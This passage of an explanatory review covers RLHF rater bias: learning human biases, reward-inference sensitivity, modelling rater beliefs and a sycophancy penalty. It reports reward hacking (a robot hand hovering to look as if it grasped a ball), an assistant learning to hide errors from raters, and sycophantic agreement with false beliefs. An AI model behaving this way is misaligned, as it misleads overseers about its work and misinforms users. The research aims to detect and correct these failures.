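Other candidate assumptions are that people act nearly optimally, that observers know what people want on some tasks, and that people make the same kinds of mistakes on similar tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested all three on simulated agents, whose true rewards the researchers knew.

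The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal and five were biased. A myopic agent considered only nearby rewards, while an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping off course and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other two had the bias towards the present that made Alice put off her paper in Steinhardt and Evans's example. One failed to foresee that a small reward on the way would tempt it, and the other took a detour to avoid the temptation. Each of the six agents also had a version with random noise added, making twelve agents.

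Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network that takes a grid and its rewards as input and outputs the probability of each move. The network's structure is modelled on a standard planning algorithm, in which the value of each square spreads repeatedly to its neighbours. Because the network is differentiable, researchers can calculate how small changes to its settings or inputs affect its output. They can therefore hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces an agent's moves, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

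Every version of the method assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. That is not enough by itself, because an agent that seeks rewards behaves just like one that perversely minimises the reverse of those rewards. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two additional assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The researchers know what the agent wants on 7,000 grids. They fit the planner on those and then use it to infer the rewards on another 1,000.
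- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The researchers know none of the agent's rewards. They train the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased agent's behaviour on 8,000 grids.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational agent, then kept it fixed while inferring the rewards. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

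| Method | Average score over the twelve agents |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows why the theorem matters in practice. This version recovered almost nothing about what the agents wanted, but it predicted their moves very well. After the researchers rearranged the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from near-optimal behaviour. Anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version in the last row.

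Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful versions. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, it scored 98.1 per cent on the optimal agent, against 86.9 per cent for the known-rewards version. They concluded that the network's imprecision lowered performance more than learning the biases raised it. Their results support this only for agents without noise. The exact algorithm beat both learning methods on all five noise-free biased agents, although it assumed the wrong planner for each. But it scored below 10 per cent on two of the noisy agents and averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve agents, well below either learning method.

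Developers could imitate the known-rewards version by asking raters to choose the more accurate reply to factual questions whose answers the developers already know. They could then learn how those raters err and use that to correct ratings on questions without a reference answer. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of questions. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The Meta figures also count against it, because the raters' lean towards agreement changed with the kind of claim, the stakes and the dataset.

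### How accurate the model of people must be

Every assumption about human error will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake in it distorts the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model of people, any set of observations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error between the two rewards is more than half of the largest error possible.

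For example, suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and an unknown number θ determines which end they like. The observer sees them set it to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But people with θ close to 0 might have a quirk that makes them greatly overvalue settings very close to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly affects their behaviour overall, yet it fully explains the one setting the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the observations fall.

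Their encouraging result is an upper limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and modelled behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence also used in the RLHF penalty. The constant c describes how sharply a person's choices distinguish one reward from another. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so a better model of people gives a tighter guarantee about their values.

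The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, it must not become more attractive again as the reward increases further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Many simple biases seem to meet the condition, but Hong and colleagues describe a small grid that breaks it, where moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

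They tested the relationship with simulated biases and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from the player's moves. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so assuming skilled play can lead to the wrong location. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and gradually mixed it into the assumed model. The error in the inferred location fell as the program's share of the model grew.

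This is good evidence that small modelling errors need not be disastrous with real people. But the researchers improved their model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to explain, which is much easier than finding out how people err. The formula's divergence also compares real and modelled behaviour at the person's true reward. The researchers could calculate it because they knew where the pad was, but a developer who does not know what raters value cannot, and the grid experiments show that predictive accuracy is a poor substitute.

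Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. By that measure, two reward functions can be very close even when they rank every course of action in opposite orders. For example, R and −R are close if all the rewards in R are near zero. Skalse and Abate also point out that the encouraging result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have, and does not establish when log-concavity holds. They instead use a distance based on how rewards rank courses of action, and find that very mild mistakes in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

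The two papers are compatible. Improving a rater model may well help in ordinary cases, but a developer cannot assume that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct values.

### When a known bias helps

Errors can even be useful to an observer who understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whether they cared a lot or a little about speed, so the manoeuvre revealed almost nothing about their preferences. A short-sighted driver who cared about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while one who cared less merged. With four possible reward functions, watching a driver who looked three steps ahead gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the right one, compared with 0.3 per cent for a driver who looked seven steps ahead.

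As in the driving example, irrational behaviour in small random environments could be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. This held for seven of the eight departures from rationality that Chan and colleagues modelled, at least at some strength. The Bradley-Terry model already relies on one of them, random error. If raters always picked the reply with the higher score, their choices would show which reply was better but not by how much. The model estimates the size of the difference from how often raters pick the lower-scoring reply.

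The benefit depends on having roughly the right model. Chan and colleagues found that treating systematically biased agents as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the observer's initial guess. They also found that assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

These findings all come from simulations, and the experiments by Hong and colleagues used games. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) nevertheless cites both papers as reasons to model bias in human feedback. That inference is plausible, but neither paper tested it on ratings.

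### A biased user who looks unbiased

An observer may not be able to tell whether someone is biased. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options, each with its own fixed success rate. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. The user learns by Thompson sampling. They keep a range of plausible success rates for each option, draw one value at random from each range and choose the option with the highest draw.

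Suppose the user has a static bias, meaning one that does not depend on what they already believe. They perceive a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Let the true rates be 0.8 and 0.4, and let the user perceive successes correctly 75 per cent of the time and mistake failures for successes 25 per cent of the time. The apparent rates are

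0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45

Now suppose an unbiased user has options that really do succeed 65 and 45 per cent of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of choosing each option in the first round. Whichever option they choose, they have the same probability of perceiving a success, so their updated beliefs and next choices follow the same distributions. The same holds for every later round. The two users therefore produce any sequence of choices with the same probability, and no number of observed choices can distinguish them. In simulations with other values of u and v, trained classifiers identified the biased user 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

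In this example the bias halves the gap between the options but keeps them in the right order. An observer who assumed the user was unbiased would know which option was better for the user but underestimate how much better. Other static biases are more harmful. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the apparent rates are 0.40 and 0.60, and the user comes to favour the worse option. That user behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom that option is better.

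The theorem depends on hiding the outcomes from the observer. When Biechy and colleagues also gave a simulated observer the true outcomes, it could distinguish the two users.

### Exposing confirmation bias with forced failures

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is different because it depends on the user's beliefs. In the version that Biechy and colleagues analyse, the user notices every success, but the chance of noticing a failure is at most

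C × (1 − m)^p

Here m is the success rate the user expects, and C and p set the strength of the bias, with p above 1. If C is 1 and p is 2, a user who expects an option to succeed 90 per cent of the time notices at most 1 per cent of its failures. This user can stay with a bad option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

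This stubbornness also makes the bias detectable. The observer can make an option fail several times in a row, whatever would otherwise have happened, and see whether the user abandons it. Suppose the user starts out expecting a success rate of 5/6, or 83 per cent, and revises it to

(5 + perceived successes) / (6 + outcomes)

After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user puts the chance of success at 5/22, or 23 per cent, and will probably leave. A biased user who has perceived every failure as a success puts it at 21/22, or 95 per cent, and will probably stay. In simulations with this starting point, about 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95 per cent of users correctly. A gentler test, which interfered only when users chose the option themselves, took 27 rounds but imposed only about ten failures on unbiased users.

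Those results are for an extremely biased user, who at the start would notice fewer than 3 failures in 10,000. Biechy and colleagues also simulated weaker biases. When the user initially noticed about one failure in nine, the stricter test reached the same accuracy in 24 rounds, but the gentler test did not reach it within 600.

Both tests can fail to detect static bias. If v is 0, the user may overlook successes but always recognises failures, so a forced failure affects the biased user and their unbiased twin identically and can't distinguish them. In the numerical example v is 0.25, so the biased user would mistake about 4 of 16 forced failures for successes. Their expectation would fall from 83 per cent to about 41 per cent, while their twin's would fall from 83 to about 23. The forced failures would separate the two users in this case, but nobody has worked out which interventions would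 do so reliably. It is also unknown whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, since the impossibility proof covers only static bias.

Biechy and colleagues did not test human users, who may not learn by Thompson sampling. They think 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in a real product, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes.

### Raters who can answer questions

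The static-bias theorem has limited relevance to factual ratings because it assumes an observer who sees only the raters' choices, and a developer can learn more than that. In the brain example, the developer can ask raters what they believe to find out how many accept the myth, and can check a textbook to confirm that it is false.

The fact sheet works like a forced failure, except that nobody has to invent anything. But confirmation bias makes the results harder to interpret. A rater who reads the sheet and still chooses the agreeing reply may want to comfort the user, or may not believe the sheet. Asking the rater again whether the myth is true should distinguish the two, if the rater answers honestly.

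That proviso is needed because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when raters can talk. The behaviour π covers every situation, including being questioned, so an answer is one more action that the planner and the reward have to explain. Answers help only if the developer assumes something about them, for instance that people usually report their beliefs accurately. This is a modest assumption when the question is about brains and the rater has no reason to lie.

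Relying on people's answers is less safe when the question is about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They also describe an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly for this reason. Researchers who ask people what they want must make assumptions about which biases affect the answers, and the answers may not show when those assumptions are wrong.

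Showing people evidence raises a similar difficulty when there is no reference answer. Suppose a rater prefers a chatbot's glowing review of a first novel, but switches to a harsher review after reading a detailed critique. The critique may have pointed out flaws that the rater cares about, or it may have persuaded them to reject a book they liked. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest distinguishing legitimate influence from manipulation by checking whether the person ends up acting badly according to their own reward function, but that requires already knowing the reward function.

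Developers can use questions with known answers to test whether critiques improve judgement, but critiques that help people spot a false claim may not help them judge a novel.

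## Modelling what the rater believes

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used raters' choices between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped it, and the raters rewarded it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

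The raters wanted the hand to grasp the object and thought it had, but it had only hovered. A reward model fitted to their choices treats them as preferences for what the hand actually did, so it rewards hovering. If the developer instead interprets each choice by what the raters believed had happened, the same choices become evidence that they value grasping.

Lang and Forré (2025) turn this idea into a rater model in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer judge reliably. The robot hand is a small early case, because the raters couldn't see the scene well enough to judge it.

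### From beliefs to values

The model describes each outcome by a list of features. Write f for how much of a feature the outcome really has, b for how much of it the rater believes it has, and v for how much the rater values it. For a yes-or-no feature, f is 1 or 0 and b is a probability. The outcome's true worth to the rater is

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

but the score behind the rater's choices is

b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …

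The developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices to get the belief-weighted scores, solves for the values, and puts those values and the true features into the first formula.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose raters care about two things. They value the hand holding the ball at 2 and the hand blocking their view at −0.4. They can see when the hand is in the way, but when it hovers in front of the ball, they are 80 per cent sure that it is holding the ball.

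| Clip | What happened (holds ball, blocks view) | What raters believe | Score behind their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed grasp in plain view | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Real grasp in plain view | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| Hovering | 0, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.2 |

With β at 1, raters prefer the real grasp to the visible failure 88 per cent of the time, and the hovering clip to the visible failure 77 per cent of the time. The developer sets the visible failure's score to 0 and recovers the other scores in the last column from these choices. The real grasp gives v₁ = 2, which is correct. If the developer knows about the 80 per cent, the hovering clip gives 0.8 × 2 + v₂ = 1.2, so v₂ = −0.4, which is also correct.

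A developer who assumes that raters saw accurately will use the second column instead of the third. The real grasp still gives v₁ = 2, but the hovering clip now gives v₂ = 1.2, as if raters valued a blocked view. Suppose the hand can't grasp the ball from the blocking position, and its attempts in plain view succeed half the time. An attempt then earns 1.0 on average and hovering earns 1.2, so training teaches the hand to hover.

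The belief model does not have to be exact to prevent this. If the developer guesses that raters were only 50 per cent sure, v₂ comes out at 0.2, which has the wrong sign, but hovering now earns much less than trying to grasp the ball. In this example, any guess above 10 per cent changes what the robot learns.

The method also needs f, a correct account of what happened. This is easy to get for the robot because a simulator records whether the hand is touching the ball. It is much harder to get when an AI system has written a long program or a legal analysis that nobody has fully checked, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

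### When the ratings fit several sets of values

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the model, in which the rater sees only part of what an AI system does and forms a belief about the whole sequence of events. In one example, a software assistant has two packages to install and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. When the second package is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater is too trusting, hiding the error scores better than showing it, so ordinary RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors.

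Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system scores higher while raters overestimate its work by more. Excessive suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. An assistant whose rater doubts that a silent installation succeeded will print a long log that the rater would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan next week's. They also prove that if the same events always produce the same log, any behaviour ordinary RLHF settles on that falls short of the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behaviour.

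They then used simulated raters in four versions of the installation task to test whether knowing the rater's beliefs helps. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three of the four. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory allowed more than one answer in that case.

A correct model of the rater's beliefs may not be enough, as the version that failed shows. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The learner can therefore use the ratings to infer only an average value for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. It can fit every rating while assigning a very high value to success with error messages off and a low value to success with them on. It may then train the assistant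 to hide its errors even though the belief model is right. Lang and colleagues construct a case where some values that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's beliefs.

The robot example has the same weakness if the real grasp is missing from the data. The developer then has only the equation 0.8v₁ + v₂ = 1.2. The true values, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −0.4, satisfy it, but so do v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1.2, which would describe raters who don't care about grasping and like to see a hand in front of the camera.

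This problem is narrower than the one Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the developer already knows how raters turn values and beliefs into choices. Lang and Forré show that the only remaining uncertainty is between sets of values that give the same belief-weighted scores. This uncertainty is harmless if those sets also give every outcome the same true worth, since it then cannot affect which outcome is better. They call a belief model complete when all the remaining uncertainty is harmless.

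In one of their examples, the rater does not detect a flaw in computer code. If b is zero for the flaw in every program, its value drops out of every score, and the developer cannot tell from the ratings whether the rater hates the flaw, loves it or doesn't care. But if raters notice the flaw in short scripts and miss it only in long programs, the developer can infer its value from their ratings of the scripts and apply that value to the long programs. This assumes that the flaw is equally bad in both places, an assumption the developer makes by listing it as a single feature.

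### Covering the true model

A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features raters have in mind or how strongly they believe in each, but Lang and colleagues prove that some error is tolerable. When the ratings leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportional error in the inferred worth of outcomes. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, if the rater's beliefs barely distinguish some outcomes from others. The result also assumes that the rest of the rater model is correct, so it does not contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that mild mistakes elsewhere in such models can do great damage.

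Lang and Forré relax the requirement in another way, by showing that a developer's belief model can differ from the true one as long as it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, whatever the rater values, some choice of values in that model reproduces both the rater's scores and the true worth of every outcome.

For instance, the raters may care only whether the hand holds the ball, while the developer's model has separate features for a gentle hold and a tight one. If the raters' beliefs in the two kinds of hold add up to their belief that the hand is holding the ball, giving both features a value of 2 reproduces the raters' scores and each clip's true worth. The developer's model therefore covers the raters' simpler one.

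If the covering model is also complete, the developer can recover the true worth of outcomes from the ratings. Because the model covers the true one, at least one set of values fits the ratings and gives the correct worths. Completeness means that every set that fits the ratings gives the same worths, so the developer can use any of them without learning how the raters divide up the world.

Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. Extra features make it easier to cover the true model, but each one adds a value that the ratings have to determine. If raters can never tell a gentle hold from a tight one, their ratings determine only an average of the two values, and a robot trained on the result might crush the ball.

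In practice, Lang and Forré propose getting the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. Such a model converts a video or a document into thousands of internal numbers, which may well encode most of what raters care about. The developer would adapt the model so that these numbers mimic the rater's beliefs. For the robot hand, that might mean a video model that is given only the raters' camera angle and makes the same mistake they did. The developer would fit values to the ratings using those numbers, then apply the same values to numbers that represent what actually happened.

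This could spare developers from writing down raters' beliefs by hand, which Lang and colleagues considered a major obstacle to their own version. That is hard because nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer, and different people believe different things. But the proposal works only if the adapted model makes the raters' mistakes and no others, and if each internal number means the same thing in the mistaken description as in the accurate one. If adapting the model changed what a number stood for, the fitted values would attach to the wrong features. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave experiments to future work, and no test of it seems to have been published since.

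### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters also have beliefs about what an AI system will do after a clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives badly, following that preference may take it off the cliff, even though the rater saw everything in the clip correctly.

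The preference model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each action by how much better it is than what the rater thinks the agent usually does, assuming the agent behaves that way afterwards. Suppose a risky move leads to either a win or an equally large loss, and a safe move leads to neither. Preferring the risky move is a mistake if the agent will lose more than half the time after making it, however well a perfect agent would do.

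Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with two cliffs. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the raters assumed a share that could be right or wrong. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, against 3.47 for raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, accurate raters produced −7.36, against −8.45 for raters who thought none were. But when a tenth of its moves were random, accurate raters did worse than raters who thought none were, by 1.47 to 3.11.

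They then ran a study in which people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Before comparing them, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks for attention and data quality, and the final analysis used 46 from each group.

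People who had seen the crash chose more cautiously than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis used only answers in which participants said they were extremely confident, so it may not describe hesitant raters.

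Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car. They asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as less confident in its safety. So beliefs probably changed. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, and the study can't separate the two effects. If values changed too, a developer who corrected only for beliefs would misread the ratings.

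They advise showing raters how the current model actually behaves before asking for preferences, and updating the demonstrations as training proceeds. They consider this manipulation if the demonstrations are unrepresentative. For example, a developer who showed only successful drives could push raters towards preferring faster driving without telling them anything false.

### Training raters to fit the formula

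Showing people demonstrations changes the rater rather than the rater model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) take this much further in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They pick a formula and try to get people to choose according to it, instead of looking for one that describes how people already choose.

They mainly compared two formulas for judging part of a journey. Partial return adds up the rewards collected along the way. Regret measures how far the traveller's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision, so it also has high regret. If raters judge decisions and the algorithm assumes they are adding up rewards, it will infer the wrong values.

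Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle gains and loses points on a grid, then chose between pairs of short routes. The researchers had taught them the point values and could therefore calculate how well each person's choices matched each formula. They also trained new agents on the choices to see how often the learned rewards led to nearly optimal play.

| What changed | People in each group | Choices moved towards partial return? | Choices moved towards regret? |
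|---|---|---|---|
| Each route's score appeared on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned it in one game and rated another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Only the question changed | 9 | Yes | Slightly, not significantly |

Developers could not display the scores in practice, because calculating them requires already knowing what raters value. Teaching the formula is more realistic, and it worked well within a single game. In a new game, the regret lesson had no measurable effect on how people chose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The lesson also had less room to improve choices, since people who had received no lesson already chose roughly as the regret formula predicts.

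The easiest change to make was to the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a further version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, a question intended to favour a third formula significantly shifted people towards regret instead. Small changes in wording can evidently affect people's choices, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

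After people learned to calculate partial return, their choices fitted that formula much more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the formula, which can leave the rewards underdetermined. Most of the groups were also very small. The significance tests compare individual choices, and each person made dozens, so the p-values probably overstate how sure we can be that other people would respond the same way.

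This could help chatbots only to a limited extent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models concerns single replies, where the differences between their formulas largely disappear. The lessons would matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The lessons would not have helped with the robot hand, because a rater who carefully adds up rewards will still count a grasp that never happened.

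Changing the rater requires less knowledge of the rater than modelling the rater's beliefs. To correct the ratings of the hovering clip by calculation, a developer needs to know roughly how sure the raters were that the hand held the ball, and needs similar estimates for every other feature that might mislead them. OpenAI could add white lines knowing only that raters were misjudging depth. Someone still had to notice the trick first, as they would have for a belief model.

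Changing the rater can also change what they value, as with the critique of a first novel, though white lines on a video are unlikely to do so. Modelling the rater's beliefs avoids that risk because it leaves the rater unchanged. Researchers can also apply it to ratings already given, and to work that people couldn't judge even with extra cues.

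## Correcting for a bias that has been named

Two papers from 2026 try to correct only for errors that researchers have already described, without fully modelling what raters believe. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a penalty on replies that endorse a user's false belief. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Horter and colleagues, instead gives less weight to ratings that an AI judge assesses as biased.

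### How training amplifies a small lean

Since ideal RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(η × score), Shapira and colleagues can calculate how much training changes any behaviour. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(η × score)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's replies, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Z is the average of exp(η × score) over the same replies. Training therefore makes a model more sycophantic exactly when the replies that endorse the false belief tend to have the larger values of exp(η × score). Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

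change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(η × score) among those replies, and m₀ is the same average among the rest.

In the brain example, 60 choices in 100 gave the agreeing reply a lead of 0.405. Suppose the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. At η = 5, training multiplies the odds by exp(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6, which brings them to 1.9. The trained model then agrees about 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the raters preferred agreement. A starting model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 7 per cent. The difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), because training has little effect on replies that the model almost never gives.

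Real replies of the same kind have different scores. When η is small, only the average scores matter, but when it is large, a few very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 3. The average correction scores only 0.3, so light training favours agreement, which rises from 20 to 23 per cent of replies at η = 0.5. At η = 2 the clear corrections dominate and agreement falls to 4 per cent. A developer who measures the effect of light training therefore can't assume that heavier training will shift replies in the same direction.

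Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as raising η.

### Which ratings produce the lean

A reward model gets its scores from ratings, but only some ratings can separate agreeing replies from corrections. A comparison between two agreeing replies shows which one raters prefer, but not whether they prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore use mixed pairs, which contain one reply of each kind. They calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply in each mixed pair, then average over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean score of agreeing replies minus that of corrections. The brain example has only one mixed pair, so the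 average is ln(60/40), or 0.405 as before.

Counting votes can wrongly predict whether training will make a model agree more. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over the correction 60 per cent of the time, except that one agreeing reply in ten is so absurd that they reject it 99 times in 100. Raters still choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement is about −0.09, because a Bradley-Terry model fits the near-unanimous rejections by giving the absurd replies a very low score. Light training on these ratings would make the model agree less.

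The statistic is also less reliable when Bradley-Terry fits the raters badly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible replies where the statistic is 0.32, even though the fitted reward model slightly favours correction. They prove that this can't happen if the reward model predicts mixed pairs well enough. For instance, if every true and predicted choice probability lies between 10 and 90 per cent, and the predictions are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average, a statistic of 0.405 guarantees that the reward model favours agreement.

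The bias is towards replies that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes. Raters can favour a reply that agrees with someone who thinks a policy works and also favour one that agrees with someone who thinks it fails. A developer who balances a dataset between the two opinions will still end up with a reward model that scores agreement more highly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this lean. Raters may find an agreeing reply kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the reply is right. If the second reason matters much, the lean should be largest when the rater also wrote the prompt, because people who state a false belief usually hold it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when people rate replies to their own prompts than when someone else rates them, but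 they did not test this. The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues fits the conjecture loosely. The lean towards invalid moral claims was by far the largest in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

If the conjecture is right, developers could reduce sycophancy just by reassigning the rating work. They would gain least on popular myths, because if 60% of people believe that we use only a tenth of our brains, a rater chosen at random will probably believe it too.

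### A penalty that cancels the amplification

Shapira and colleagues do not try to eliminate sycophancy. They require only that training should not increase it, so the trained model may agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model did. Many models meet that requirement, and from these they pick the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can get it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

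corrected score = score − λA, applied only when the user's belief is false

λ = (1/η) × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative

In the brain example, m₁/m₀ is exp(η × 0.405), so λ is 0.405 for any η. The penalty removes the agreeing reply's entire lead, and the model keeps agreeing 20 per cent of the time. In the example with a few very clear corrections, λ is about 0.40 at η = 0.5. At η = 2, λ is zero because training already reduces agreement.

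Because λ lowers the score of every agreeing reply by the same amount, the ranking within the agreeing replies stays the same, as does the ranking within the corrections. The model therefore still learns what else raters taught it about clarity or tone, which a cruder penalty could easily damage.

The remaining 20 per cent may be a serious problem. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models predated preference training, and this correction would leave that part in place. A developer could use a larger penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.72 would reduce agreement to 5 per cent, but someone would have to decide that 5 per cent was the right target.

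The calculation also gives the same λ whether the 60 raters were mistaken or knew the truth and preferred a pleasant answer. In the second case, the penalty overrides their preference. Shapira and colleagues treat any increase in agreement with false beliefs as a fault. That rule is reasonable for a chatbot that people consult for facts, but it is an assumption about what raters should want and doesn't come from the ratings.

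Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs, set so that agreement does not rise on average. A single λ will over-correct where raters favour agreement only slightly and under-correct where they favour it strongly.

### Tests on reward models

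Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from a sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's answer and asks whether it is certain. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored all the replies.

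The agreeing replies had a higher average score than the truthful ones on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, a minority but enough to matter. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The estimate is rough. Instructions to support the user may also make a reply warmer or more confident, and a reward model could be responding to those qualities. Commercial reward models are often much larger than these. The test prompts are supposed to contain false beliefs, but one asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is neither true nor false.

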